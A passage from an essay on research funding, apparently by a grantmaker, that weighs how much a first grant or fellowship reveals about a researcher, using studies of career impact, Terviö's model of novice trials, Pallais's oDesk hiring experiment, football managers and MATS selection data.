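| Ibrahim and Zaki | dependent packages | 25% | 2.0 | $13,000 |
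| Bonhomme, one author | journal quality | 33% | 2.4 | $21,000 |
| Janosov and colleagues, sciences | citations | 44–48% | 3.0–3.3 | $32,000–36,000 |

The project-return model is wrong in every row, but the test covers the $15,000 net cost only in the last two.

Even these values are too high for a funder who must decide soon after the project ends, with only a draft and perhaps a few early reactions to judge. The citation studies measured results after ten years. If only half of the variance in the funder's early score reflects the project's true value, the test at *r* = 0.3 is worth about $9,600 instead of $18,000.

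One recent paper appears to give a much lower figure, and another a much higher one. The lower figure comes from *Top performers and top journals* (2026), where lasting differences between authors account for less than 1% of the remaining variance in who becomes a top performer. But that model already controls for how much each scientist publishes and in which journals. A funder would count those as part of what a good researcher brings to the next project, so the figure excludes much of the person effect.

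At the other end, *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) attributes 46% of the variance in output between researchers to differences in productivity. The estimates rest on researchers' beliefs about themselves. A researcher at the 90th percentile believes they are about 30 times as productive as one at the 10th. In the physicists' data, *Q* at the 90th percentile is only about three times *Q* at the 10th. The two ratios need not match, because total output and citations per paper are different quantities. Still, a funder would be unwise to use applicants' confidence as an estimate of *r*.

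### How long the effect lasts

The formula treats the person effect as permanent, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) found in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* that a person's level changes over time. In the records of about 20,000 scientists, the two most-cited papers of a career came back to back 1.57 times as often as expected by chance. The pattern fitted a model in which each person has a usual level and, for a limited time, a higher one. About 90% of the scientists had at least one hot streak, and most of those had only one. Streaks lasted a median of 4.8 years and could begin at any point in a career.

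A very good first result may therefore come from someone in the middle of a streak. Their next project is likely to be good too, but a project ten years later may be back at their usual level. A funder who takes two years to arrange follow-on funding could miss much of the benefit.

Ibrahim and Zaki separated lasting differences from fading ones by measuring how strongly the impacts of a person's works correlate when the works are *k* places apart. They fitted

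correlation = *A* + *B* × *ρᵏ*

where *A* is the lasting part and the other term shrinks as the works get further apart. In their main analysis, the lasting part made up only about 19% of *A* + *B*. They are cautious about this split, because for two and a half years they had no data on which packages depended on which, and had to fill the gap by interpolation. When they left those years out, the lasting part rose to 35% in one half of the contributors and 100% in the other.

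The multiplier also works for later projects if *r* is replaced by the correlation between the first project and the later one. Suppose the funder will make five separate $200,000 decisions about the same person, each based on the first result. If the correlation stays at 0.3, the test is worth about $89,000. If it is 0.3 for the next project and 0.1 for the four after that, the test is worth about $23,000. So it is a mistake to apply the next project's multiplier to a whole career.

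Some evidence suggests that early differences in productivity last. *Are Scientists Changing their Research Productivity Classes When They Move Up the Academic Ladder?* (2024) reports a strong link between being among the most productive assistant professors and later being among the most productive associate professors. But early success can also bring more time, better students and a better post, so it may have caused some of that persistence.

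### What carries over may not be talent

A stable *Q* could reflect reputation or a good position as well as skill. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far *Q* depends on education or institution, and that the mathematics would be the same if it did. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), Simkin shows that an upgraded version of his older model could also account for the pattern that Sinatra's team explained by talent. In the older model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy other references from those papers' lists, so papers become famous by chance.

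If a person's papers attract citations because the person is well known, the funder can correctly predict that the next paper will be cited more, but that paper may be no more useful. An *r* estimated from citations would then overstate the value of finding that person.

*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) reports that changing employers has, on average, almost no effect on how much researchers publish, and that its effects on citation impact are small and not statistically significant in any discipline. If the employer were responsible for most of a researcher's *Q*, a move should change it more than that. This is evidence against the current employer as the explanation, but not against reputation, which a professor keeps after moving. A newcomer with a first grant has little reputation, so a good early result from a newcomer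 may be better evidence of skill than the same result from a professor.

Most of these data also predate AI tools, which may have changed the person effect. The effect would shrink if the tools help weaker workers most and grow if they mostly help people who are already ahead. Ibrahim and Zaki compared the same contributors before 2020 and after January 2023. The lasting share rose, but by about as much as it had in an earlier group that simply grew older. Their final comparison included only 421 people and could not rule out a change of about 0.23 in either direction, which is nearly as large as the share itself. The data end in September 2025.

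### A simulation in which talent hardly matters

*Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) reaches a conclusion that would undermine the case for funding people again because they did well the first time. It simulates 1,000 people over 40-year careers. They all start with 10 units of capital and have fixed talent scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Lucky and unlucky events move around at random. An unlucky event halves the capital of anyone it touches, while a lucky one doubles it with a probability equal to the person's talent.

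In one run, the most successful person had a talent of 0.61 and finished with 2,560 units, while the most talented, at 0.89, finished with less than one unit. Over 100 runs, someone with a talent above 0.8 came first only 3% of the time, partly because so few people were that talented. Talent still helped, since the most talented person in each run finished with about 63 units on average, against about 33 for people of average talent.

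Pluchino and colleagues then handed out money every five years under different rules and counted how many talented people (those with talent above 0.7) finished with more than they started with. Without funding, 32% did. Giving five units each time to the most successful tenth raised this to 34%, while giving the same amount to a random tenth raised it to 50%. Giving one unit to everybody, which cost twice as much in total, raised it to 69%.

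These results follow largely from the rules of the simulation. People met an average of 1.35 lucky events in a career, so someone one standard deviation more talented than average could expect to gain only 0.135 extra doublings. The random number of events varies far more than that from person to person. A rough calculation puts talent's share of the variance in the logarithm of final capital below 1%. With *r* that low, past success is nearly useless as a guide, and under the formula above a funder should also ignore it. The simulation shows what would follow if *r* were close to zero, but it provides no evidence that *r* is that low, and the career studies point to figures between 14% and 48%.

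The simulation's scoring of the funding rules also favours spreading the money. Someone who already has 500 units counts as a success with or without more, so a grant to them can hardly raise the score, however talented they are. A funder who cares about the total value of research would want to know what that person could do with the extra money. Still, the simulation gives funders good reason not to look only at accumulated success, because a long list of past grants and prizes may mostly reflect one lucky break that led to others.

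### Counting the same gain twice

One could object that adding the value of information counts the same gain twice, because a good model of returns already includes everything the grantee goes on to do. Whether this is right depends on what the funder counts as returns.

Take 100 first grants of $20,000, each producing $5,000 of output, with *r* = 0.3 and the same $200,000 decision afterwards. About 26 grantees receive follow-on funding. It costs $5.1 million and produces work worth $6.9 million, so the gain from choosing well is $1.8 million. A funder could do the accounts in several ways:

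| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Output of the first projects, minus the first grants | −$1.5 million |
| The same, plus the value of information | +$0.3 million |
| Everything the grantees produce, minus all the grants | +$0.3 million |
| Everything the grantees produce, minus all the grants, plus the value of information | +$2.1 million |
| Everything the grantees produce, minus only the first grants | +$5.4 million |

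The project-return model values the programme at −$1.5 million, which would be a reason not to run it. Either of the methods that give +$0.3 million is correct. The +$2.1 million figure contains the double counting described in the objection, because the value of the 26 people's work already includes the gain from choosing them. The +$5.4 million figure is worse because it treats the follow-on money as free. If the follow-on funder also claims credit for the same work, the two funders' combined claims will exceed the value of what the grantees produced.

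The safest method is to compare two complete histories, one with the first grant and one without, and to include every later cost in both. In this example, nobody receives follow-on funding in the history without first grants, so there is nothing to subtract. If a university would have hired some of the 26 anyway, the total has to exclude whatever they would have produced there.

A funder can estimate the value of a grant's information separately in two steps. It first assumes that every later funding decision stays as it would have been without the grant, and counts the benefits that remain, such as the paper or the skills the grantee gained. It then lets those decisions respond to the grant's result and counts only the additional gain, so no benefit is counted twice.

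Some common arguments for small grants already include the later gains. EA Funds argues that larger grants to established organisations depend on the small ones that got those organisations started. If it credits a first grant with everything an organisation later achieves, it should not add more for what the grant revealed. The same applies to the Y Combinator figures, because a successful start-up's market value includes what it built with money from later investors, who had seen its early results before investing. An early investor's return partly corrects for the cost of that money, since later investors receive a share of the company in exchange, but a charity's accounts contain no such correction.

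A model fitted to figures like these may estimate the total value of a first grant correctly, but it doesn't show where that value came from. If the funder in the example cancelled its follow-on budget and no other funder replaced it, the programme would go from a gain of $0.3 million to a loss of $1.5 million. A model that treats each grant as one draw from a fat-tailed distribution would still forecast the same returns.

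## Who benefits when a funder discovers a good researcher

In the accounts for 100 first grants, one funder paid for the tests and also collected the $1.8 million gain from choosing well. In practice, a charity may make the first grant and a university may hire the grantee two years later. The university then gets a better researcher and the researcher gets a better job, but the charity that paid for the test gets no share of the gain. Employers face the same problem whenever they hire a novice, and labour economists have studied it.

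### Why employers try too few novices

Marko Terviö set out the problem in *Superstars and Mediocrities* (2009). He models an industry with a fixed number of jobs. Nobody, including the novice, knows how talented a novice is until one period of work reveals it to everyone. The novice can then stay in the industry for up to *T* more periods or leave for an ordinary job.

Suppose an employer hires a novice who turns out to be superb. Its rivals learn this at the same time, and they bid up the novice's pay until a star is no more profitable to employ than anyone else. The first employer has to match their offers or lose the star. If the novice turns out to be hopeless, the first employer alone pays for the wasted period.

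The industry as a whole would do best to keep everyone above some cut-off and replace everyone below it with new novices. The best cut-off, *c*, satisfies

*c* − *m* = *T* × average of max(*t* − *c*, 0)

Here *m* is the average talent of novices and *t* is the talent of a particular novice. The left side is the output lost by trying a novice, which is what someone exactly at the cut-off would have produced in the job minus what an average novice produces. The right side is the expected benefit. In each of the *T* later periods, the industry gains the amount by which the novice beats the cut-off, or nothing if the novice falls short and leaves. As long as the benefit is larger than the loss, the industry should raise the cut-off and try more people.

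Suppose talent is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each point is worth $1,000 of output per period, and people can work for ten periods after their trial. The average novice scores 50, and the best cut-off for keeping someone after the trial is about 77. About 23% of novices beat it, by 11.6 points on average, so the expected later gain from trying a novice is about 27 points (0.23 × 11.6 × 10), which equals the gap between the cut-off and the average novice. Novices then hold about 30% of the jobs, and the average talent of everyone at work is also 77. The two figures match because a job yields 77 points per period on average under the best policy, so the industry should start a new round of trials in any job whose holder scores less than that.

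Novices have the best reason to bear the $27,000 cost of each trial, because those who succeed will receive the higher pay. They would have to work the trial period for $27,000 less than the ordinary wage, and at the best cut-off their later earnings would make up for it on average. But many novices have no savings, the law may set a minimum wage, and courts will rarely enforce a promise to work for low pay for years in return for a trial.

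If novices cannot pay anything, employers will prefer anyone known to score above 50 to someone untried. The cut-off falls to 50 and average talent to about 71. Just over half of the experienced workers then score between 50 and 77, and employers would have replaced them under the best policy. Stars also cost more, since employers have fewer good people to choose from. Someone who scores 95 earns $45,000 a period above the ordinary wage, compared with about $18,000 under the best policy.

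An outsider can make up the difference by subsidising each trial:

| Subsidy per trial | Cut-off | Share of jobs held by novices | Average talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50 | 17% | 70.8 |
| $10,000 | 60 | 20% | 74.0 |
| $20,000 | 70 | 25% | 76.3 |
| $27,000 | 77 | 30% | 76.8 |
| $40,000 | 90 | 50% | 72.5 |

A subsidy of $20,000 recovers about 90% of the lost talent, so the outsider doesn't need to get the amount exactly right. But a subsidy can also be too large. At $40,000, employers let go of people who score 89 to make room for novices who score 50 on average.

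The industry's loss from trying too few novices also grows with how long people work after their trial. The loss would be only about a quarter of a point of average talent if they worked one later period instead of ten, and about 11 points if they worked thirty.

### Mediocre managers in English football

Football managers are a good test of the theory because clubs can't judge their ability until they have run a team, and their results are then public. Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022), in *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, used four decades of results to estimate how good experienced managers were when a new club hired them. More than a fifth were worse than the average recent novice. About 40%, including that fifth, fell below the cut-off that would have maximised managers' average ability in the long run.

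Replacing the 40% with novices would have raised average ability by 0.1 standard deviations. That sounds small, but Peeters says it would mean two or three more managers like Jürgen Klopp or Pep Guardiola in each generation, according to Erasmus School of Economics' *Are coaches of top-tier football clubs actually mediocre?*

Terviö's original model can explain only about half of these hires, because even a club that cannot charge novices for a trial should prefer an average novice to someone it knows to be worse. An earlier version of the study, *The inefficient advantage of experience in the market for football managers* (2017), adds that an extremely poor hire may bankrupt a club. A club close to relegation has little chance of winning the league even under a brilliant novice, and a terrible one could send it down, so it wants a manager it knows is not terrible. Erasmus School of Economics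 reports that the preference for safe managers exists mainly among clubs with limited budgets.

These figures depend on estimates of ability, which may be too low for some managers who had bad luck or injured players. A club may also have had good reasons to think a particular manager would suit it. Still, the explanation fits small research organisations well. A laboratory with five staff and one year of funding may reasonably turn down a candidate whom a large university could take a chance on.

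### An experiment with data-entry workers

The football records cannot show what would have happened if clubs had tried more novices. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, answered the equivalent question for freelancers by hiring workers at random in a 2010 experiment on oDesk, a website for remote freelance work. After each job, employers had to rate the worker from one to five, and the rating appeared on the worker's public profile.

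Pallais invited data-entry workers to apply for a ten-hour job copying census records into a spreadsheet. From the 3,767 who applied and asked for $3 an hour or less, she hired 952 at random. About three-quarters of these had never had a job on the site. The other 2,815 applicants served as a control group.

Everyone who did the work received a rating. Half of the 952 workers could get only a coarse evaluation, which added at most a bland sentence saying they had been a pleasure to work with. The other half could get a detailed evaluation, which described their speed and accuracy and whether they had met the deadline and followed instructions. The university's ethics committee allowed detailed comments only for people rated four or higher, because it worried that bad reviews would harm workers.

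Over the next two months, leaving out the experimental job itself, the groups did as follows:

| | Not hired | Hired, coarse evaluation | Hired, detailed evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who found any job | 12% | 30% | no significant difference from coarse |
| Novices' average earnings | $10 | $27 | no significant difference from coarse |
| Experienced workers who found any job | 55% | 53% | 69% |
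| Experienced workers' average earnings | $121 | $101 | $187 |

A first job and a bland review nearly tripled what novices earned. The effect on those who did the work was probably larger, because the figures include the 18% of people Pallais hired who never did it and so received no rating. For people who already had a record on the site, another bland review made no significant difference, but a detailed one helped a great deal. For novices and experienced workers combined, a job from Pallais, which cost her $16.64 per worker, raised later earnings by about $20 after two months and $66 after six.

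More information did not help everyone. Among people with a rating of four or five, a comment revealing that they had met the deadline raised their earnings over two months by $24, while one revealing that they had missed it lowered their earnings by $35.

Pallais still had to show that information, rather than learning on the job, was responsible. The workers had little chance to learn, since they worked for only 7.6 hours on average and received no training. Learning also cannot explain why detailed evaluations had a larger effect than coarse ones, because both groups did the same task.

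The ratings appeared 9 to 11 days after work began, so their effect can be separated from any sign of quality that other employers saw in the hiring itself. In the week when profiles showed only that Pallais had hired someone, the people she hired found no more jobs elsewhere than the control group did. In the week after the ratings appeared, they found more.

The detailed comments probably didn't impress employers just by being detailed, since they followed a formula, were often unflattering, and rarely set an applicant apart: 88% of later applications from workers with a detailed comment went to employers who had another applicant with one. The hired workers applied for more jobs than the control group, but each application was also more likely to succeed. Their gains held steady over time. If Pallais had rated them too generously, the gains should have shrunk as later employers found out.

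The hired workers might simply have taken jobs from others. To check this, Pallais compared oDesk's 74 job categories before and after the experiment. Employment rose and wages fell in the categories that the experiment affected most. She estimated that the workers she hired gained 1,010 hours of work a week while total work on the site increased by 950 hours, so they displaced very little other work. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because she did not assign the categories at random.

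Over six months, Pallais's hiring led to extra employment that raised workers' earnings by about $52,000 and employers' profits by about $2,800. Pallais spent about $16,000 on the hiring and got nothing usable from the work. After she subtracted the value of everyone's time, the market as a whole was still at least $2,700 better off, on conservative assumptions. The employers' gain is probably underestimated, because she could not measure what they gained by hiring better people for jobs they would have filled anyway.

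### Could novices pay for their own trials?

Novices on oDesk could not offer to work for a negative wage, but they could have offered to work for a low one. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, found that only 17% of inexperienced applicants for data-entry jobs on a large freelancing site bid below the employer's stated budget, although they were competing with people who had good reviews.

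The team tested whether a low bid would help. They created four freelancer profiles, two with a job history and two without, and applied with all four to 703 jobs. One profile of each kind bid the full budget and the other bid 80% of it. Employers contacted novices 3.4% of the time at the full price and 5.3% at the lower one. They also contacted experienced freelancers 5.3% of the time at the full price, so a 20% discount made up for having no job history.

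In a survey, 44% of novices agreed that clients may take a low price as a sign of low quality. Ahmed and her colleagues ran a second experiment with the 481 novices they had hired from 37 low- and middle-income countries for a standard task. They told some of these workers how their performance compared with that of other novices, then invited all of them to apply for another job. In some invitations, they added that the employer would not judge new freelancers by their prices.

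Of the novices who received neither piece of information, 5.5% bid below the budget. The sentence about prices raised this to 20.5%, for good and poor performers alike. Feedback on performance raised it to 14.4%, entirely because more good performers bid low. Fewer than 3% of the novices had correctly guessed their standing on all three measures of performance, so many good ones did not know that they could gain by bidding low to build a reputation. Ahmed and colleagues calculate that a typical novice would need about 200 applications, costing $290 in fees, to learn by trial and error how employers respond to low bids.

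*Bidding for Reputation* (Cui, 2025) reports that new workers on a large online platform do bid low at first and raise their bids once they have experience and reviews. Cui tracks how bids change with experience, while Ahmed and colleagues compare bids with the employer's budget. Cui also points out that trying a new seller informs later buyers but takes business away from other sellers.

Novices can therefore pay for part of their trial, at least when it is short. Many would-be researchers do this by writing blog posts in the evenings or accepting a stipend well below what they could earn elsewhere. A novice who offers a 20% discount on a day of data entry gives up only a few dollars, but most people without savings or wealthy parents can't afford six months without a salary. A first grant adds most when the applicant could not have afforded the trial without it, and may add little when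 they would have done the work anyway.

### A grant that helps other people choose

A first grant works much like the subsidy in Terviö's model, except that the money usually goes to the novice instead of an employer. Adam Gleave argued in a public question-and-answer session with the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) that most employers are rightly averse to risk. Firing people hurts morale, and internships and probation periods take up a lot of supervisors' time, so organisations often turn down candidates who might be excellent but might also be poor. Paying such a person to work independently for a while can "derisk" them, because they will have more work to show the next employer.

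In the worked example with 1,000 candidates, employers would reject everyone without first grants. With the grants, 250 candidates produce a good signal, and employers gain $43 million by hiring all of them. The funder has a net loss of $15 million, so it should stop making the grants if it counts only its own returns. But the combined net gain to employers and the funder is $28 million.

Derisking has limits in this example, since 72% of the people employers hire are still ordinary. An employer who finds it painful to let people go might hire only candidates who are more likely than not to be exceptional, and would still reject all 250. A second good result, with errors independent of the first, would raise a candidate's chance of being exceptional from 28% to 58%. One grant may therefore not be enough for the most cautious employers.

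At that time the fund could not have made full use of its own discoveries. Another manager, Oliver Habryka, wrote in the same session that supporting three organisations at $500,000 a year would use almost all of the fund's budget. He preferred to specialise in early grants and leave established projects to other funders. So apart from the renewals the fund could afford, the value of what it learned depended on what others did with it.

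Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for others and its owner cannot easily exclude anyone. Knowledge about an idea is close to a public good. If a $20,000 project shows that a method fails, a dozen laboratories can all avoid that method. Knowledge about a person fits the definition less well, because a dozen laboratories can learn that someone is good but only one can employ them full-time. Multiplying the $43,000 value of a test by the number of laboratories that hear the result would therefore overstate its benefit.

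Each funder may still wait for another to pay. Suppose three funders are equally likely to be the one that offers follow-on funding. The test is worth $43,000 to the three together but only about $14,300 to each, which is less than its net cost of $15,000. If each funder counts only the benefit to its own portfolio, none makes the grant, and together they miss a gain of $28,000. They could solve the problem by splitting the net cost and paying $5,000 each.

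### Where the comparison with employers weakens

A charity that wants more good research succeeds when it discovers a star, whoever goes on to pay the researcher's salary, whereas a firm that loses its discovery to a rival has wasted its money. If the charity values the gains of others as its own, Terviö's argument gives it no reason to try too few people. The argument also helps explain why a charity can be useful here, since employers who answer for their own budgets will leave some talent undiscovered.

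Real charities may not count everyone's gains. Donors like to hear about successes that a fund can claim credit for, and a grantee who thrives at a university after one small grant is a less impressive example than an organisation the fund built up over years. A fund that counts everyone's gains must also count everyone's losses, including those of the people its grantees displace.

Displacement could be much worse in research than it was on oDesk, where employers could easily create more ten-hour jobs. In the 2020 session, one participant said that all entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that one could infer little about an applicant from a rejection. Asya Bergal, another of the fund's managers, agreed, and Gleave largely agreed. He added that he often saw AI PhD programmes reject extremely talented people who would have got an offer a few years earlier.

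When posts are that scarce, a discovery is worth only the difference in value between the new person's work and that of whoever would otherwise have had the post. Suppose a laboratory has one opening and would otherwise hire someone whose work it expects to be worth $340,000. Hiring a grantee with a good signal, whose work is expected to be worth $372,000, then adds only $32,000, compared with $172,000 in the original example. Gleave thought that if organisations were growing too slowly, he would rather help them grow faster. Money for new posts and money for first grants may each be worth more when the other is available.

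In research, the gain may also go to different people than it did on oDesk, where workers received most of the measured benefit as pay. A charity that cares about research results would be disappointed if its grants mainly raised the salaries of the people it discovered. But researchers' pay probably follows the value of their work much less closely than freelancers' pay does, so more of the gain should go to their employers and to people who use the research.

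Data entry is also far easier to judge than research. Pallais could measure errors and speed within days, but it may take years to see whether a research project was worthwhile, and experts may still disagree. In Terviö's model, one period of work reveals talent exactly. If it revealed only enough to spread people's estimated talent from 25 to 75, instead of from 0 to 100, and later work revealed nothing more, the loss from trying too few novices would fall from 6 points to 3.

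Pallais gave reasons why the effects she found might be smaller or larger in other markets. Employers on oDesk knew less about applicants than most employers do, which made reviews especially valuable, but they could also hire someone with a click and dismiss them without penalty. Where hiring costs more, employers have a stronger reason to avoid novices, so discovering the good ones may matter more. Research jobs have high hiring costs, but their applicants usually have degrees and references. Her experiment is therefore good evidence that employers use public information about novices, but much weaker evidence about how large a research grant's benefit would be.

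### Results that stay private

Terviö and Pallais both assume that everyone sees the result. In research, a supervisor may know that a junior colleague had the central idea in a paper, while outsiders see only a list of authors. Vohra (2025), in *Unraveling and Inefficient Matching*, studies employers who can poach each other's workers. When rivals cannot easily judge someone who already works elsewhere, employers have a reason to hire people too early, before learning much about them, because this stops rivals from learning how good those people are. Early hiring disappears when rivals can judge very well, though low-ranked firms' incentives still lead to some bad matches.

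If a firm's rivals can't tell that a novice has turned out well, the firm can keep the novice without paying a star's wage, which gives it more reason to try novices. A charity that doesn't employ its grantees gets no such benefit from keeping what it learns private. If its managers read an excellent final report and don't share it, the knowledge helps nobody else.

Others can learn something about a researcher from a grant, since the funder chose them over many other applicants. Pallais hired at random, so her experiment cannot show how informative such a choice is. But a funder's name on a CV is a poor substitute for the work itself. In the model of *Self-Employment as a Career Investment* (2025), outsiders learn much less from knowing only which group of recruits someone belonged to than from observing ability directly. A laboratory can judge a grantee's work for itself if the grantee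 has a public draft or working code.

A grant can also hurt a researcher's reputation if it is not renewed. Pallais notes that if employers have private information about the people they hire, others will think less of a worker whom the first employer does not rehire. Funders may likewise think less of a grantee who is not funded for a second year, even if the first fund had simply run out of money. The Long-Term Future Fund sometimes forwarded applications to other funders, with the applicant's permission, but in 2020 it had no systematic way to help grantees find further support. Gleave considered demo days, at which start-ups present their work to investors, but was not sure there were enough potential funders to make them worthwhile.

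Bad results are even less likely to spread. Grantees seldom advertise a failed project, and a funder may not want to embarrass them. In the worked example, another test is worth nothing after a bad signal. But a second funder who hasn't heard about the first result will make the same $20,000 grant, with an expected loss of about $15,800.

Funders could avoid much of this loss by telling each other in confidence which grants had gone badly. But a grantee who expected that might choose a safer project, and funders would then learn less from the result. A failure can also count against a researcher for years after it has stopped being informative, especially if the project was a long shot that the funder had encouraged.

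## How much a grant or fellowship reveals about a person

How much a failed project should count against a researcher depends on what else the funder knows. By the end of a first grant, the funder has read the application and whatever the grantee finished, and has perhaps heard from a referee. It also knows whether the grantee meets deadlines and wants to continue. Funders have seldom checked which of these things predict good research later. Some of the most detailed data come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers for about three months, mostly in Berkeley and London.

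### Applications and references

MATS (2026) ran 31 analyses of its recent cohorts to help it choose the next one. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 got offers. In earlier cohorts, mentors rated each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how well applications predicted the average of those four ratings. The predictors were a coding test, education and counts of relevant experience, plus, in the two later cohorts, scores from reviewers who had read the applications. Together they accounted for 8% of the variance in the first cohort, 34% in the second and 26% in the third.

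Those percentages are too high, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 people for a regression with five or nine predictors. Five columns of random numbers would "explain" about 9% of the variance in the first cohort, which is more than the real features did. The usual correction for this reduces the percentages to roughly zero in the first cohort, 24% in the second and 12% in the third.

But mentors rate only the people who got in, so the same figures understate how much an application reveals about applicants in general. Suppose that application scores correlate at 0.5 with later performance among everyone who applies. Among the top-scoring 5%, whose scores barely differ, the correlation would be only about 0.21. An application can therefore be quite useful for identifying people to reject but poor for ranking the finalists. MATS similarly calls fine ranking within the top fifth "largely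 guesswork".

On MATS's coding test, for example, an admitted applicant had outscored a rejected one 70% to 78% of the time, but MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the scores did not predict mentors' ratings. Selecting applicants by their scores would weaken the correlation between scores and ratings even if the test were useful. Still, a correlation of about zero in three cohorts gives MATS little reason to keep relying on the test, and the overview recommends dropping it or giving it less weight.

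MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compared reviewers' scores with simple counts of an applicant's achievements. Reviewers' scores for independence, publications, technical execution and motivation explained 16% and 18% of the variance in two cohorts, while the counts explained 5% and 6%.

The evidence on references is thinner. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from one cohort. Those with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10, and the others averaged 7.31. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning did slightly worse than the rest. Knowing that a referee worked in AI safety added no predictive information beyond the reviewers' scores. However, the analysis covered only where referees worked, not what they wrote. A funder can presumably learn much more from what an applicant's supervisor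 of a year writes than from where that supervisor works.

*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), a blog post advising new grantmakers, argues that if other funders could have supported a project and none did, they may know something bad about it. The post recommends asking them.

### The finished work, and whether the grantee wants to continue

Past research predicts later research to some extent. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that applications could separate fellows who went on to publish from those who didn't about three-quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing. The reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record contributed most. The analysts tested their predictions on the same small groups they had fitted them to, so the real accuracy is probably lower. The typical applicant for a first grant also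 has no publication record for reviewers to score.

Publications take a long time to appear. About six months after one cohort ended, 12 of its 87 fellows had published something. In another cohort, which had about two years to publish, 26 of 42 had. A funder deciding on follow-on funding soon after a six-month grant will usually have to judge a draft.

Drafts are hard to judge. MATS fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers grade it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these grades correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts, and hardly at all with later publications. A grantmaker who reads a final report without watching the work is in much the same position as these reviewers. The comparison isn't exact, since a plan contains fewer results than a report, and the reviewers may have been grading something other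 than what mentors value. Still, the weak correlations should make a grantmaker less confident in a quick reading of a well-written document.

Even several years of research may not predict what someone does afterwards. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied graduates of programmes that train people as both doctors and scientists. At two universities, neither applicants' records nor their publications during the PhD predicted whether they would later work in the kind of place the programmes had trained them for. People can leave research for many reasons besides being bad at it, so this is evidence about careers more than ability. A funder hoping to find a lifelong researcher needs to predict both ability and career.

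Speed and reliability are easy to observe, but there is little published evidence that grantees who meet their deadlines do better research later. In Pallais's experiment on oDesk, employers paid more for workers who had met a deadline. Research deadlines are less informative because applicants often set them before knowing how hard the project is. A grantee who finishes two months late may have been careless or may have found an error that justified the delay. Ignoring emails for half the grant and then offering no explanation is a clearer sign of unreliability.

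The grantee's wish to continue is harder to interpret. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants had applied before. Returning applicants did better overall, but the gap was much smaller among those who reached the final stage. Persistence may be a good sign, or people who came close last time may be more likely to try again. MATS did not know how far each returning applicant had got before.

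A grantee who asks for more money may believe in the project or may need the income. A decision to stop is more credible because the grantee gives up money. If someone returns the last $8,000 of a grant and explains why the method can't work, a funder should probably be more willing to support their next idea.

### Why one failure says little

A funder can't tell from a disappointing report why a project failed. The researcher may have been weak or the idea bad, but the project may also have had too little time, nobody to point out an obvious mistake, or bad luck.

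Suppose a funder supports 400 projects. Half the researchers are good and half the ideas are good, and the two are unrelated, so each combination accounts for 100 projects. The success rates are invented.

| | Good idea | Bad idea |
|---|---|---|
| Good researcher | 70 succeed, 30 fail | 20 succeed, 80 fail |
| Weak researcher | 20 succeed, 80 fail | 5 succeed, 95 fail |

Of the 285 failures, 110 belong to good researchers. A failure therefore lowers the chance that the researcher is good from 50% to 39%, and lowers the chance that the idea is good by the same amount. A success is more informative, raising the chance that the researcher is good to 78%. A funder who never gave anyone a second grant after a failure would turn away 110 of the 200 good researchers.

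Lack of time, lack of supervision and bad luck explain why 30 projects fail despite a good researcher and a good idea. If the funder can identify such a case, it should hardly hold the failure against the person. For example, it could ask how the grantee spent the time and learn that they waited four months for access to a dataset.

A second project on a different idea helps the funder judge the researcher separately from the original idea. In this example, a good researcher given an idea of unknown quality succeeds 45% of the time, and a weak researcher 12.5%. If the second project succeeds, the chance that the researcher is good rises from 39% to 69%. If it fails too, the chance falls to 28%. The funder could learn about the original idea by giving it to someone else, and the same figures would apply to the idea.

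A mentor's report can serve the same purpose as a second grant. If the mentor knows that the idea was bad, the failure is almost no evidence about the researcher, and the probability that the researcher is good is still 46%. If the mentor knows that the idea was good, the probability drops to 27%. Some mentors can also judge the researcher directly. After a failed project, a favourable report from a mentor who correctly judges 80% of both good and weak researchers would raise the probability to 72%, slightly more than a successful second project would. An unfavourable report would lower it to 14%.

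These figures assume that the project's failure doesn't affect the mentor's opinion, which is doubtful. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor explained 60% to 69% of the variation in mentors' four ratings. It interprets this as a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. But research skills may themselves be correlated, and the ratings alone can't show which explanation is right. If disappointment made mentors so harsh that after a failure they praised only half of the good researchers and a tenth of the weak ones, an unfavourable report would lower the probability to 26% instead of 14%, about as much as a second failed project would.

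A person can also be good at something the project didn't test. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), by a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, explains that most serious applications fail because of doubts about the applicant or their fit with the project. Someone with a badly planned research proposal might make an excellent operations manager or founder, but grant evaluation isn't designed to find that out.

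### What a mentor sees

A fellowship costs more than most first grants but adds supervision. Two similar programmes to compare with MATS are Astra, which belongs to Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and Pivotal's fellowship in London. The details below come from MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* and a post by Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026), *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*. MATS's stages and alumni figure come from its main application page.

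| | MATS, winter 2027 | Astra, from September 2026 | Pivotal, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | general application and reasoning test; central assessments; review by mentors, often with interviews and work tests | application; coding test and reference check; work tests; interview | application; video interview; work task from the mentor; personal interview |
| Length | 12 weeks | about 6 months | 9 weeks |
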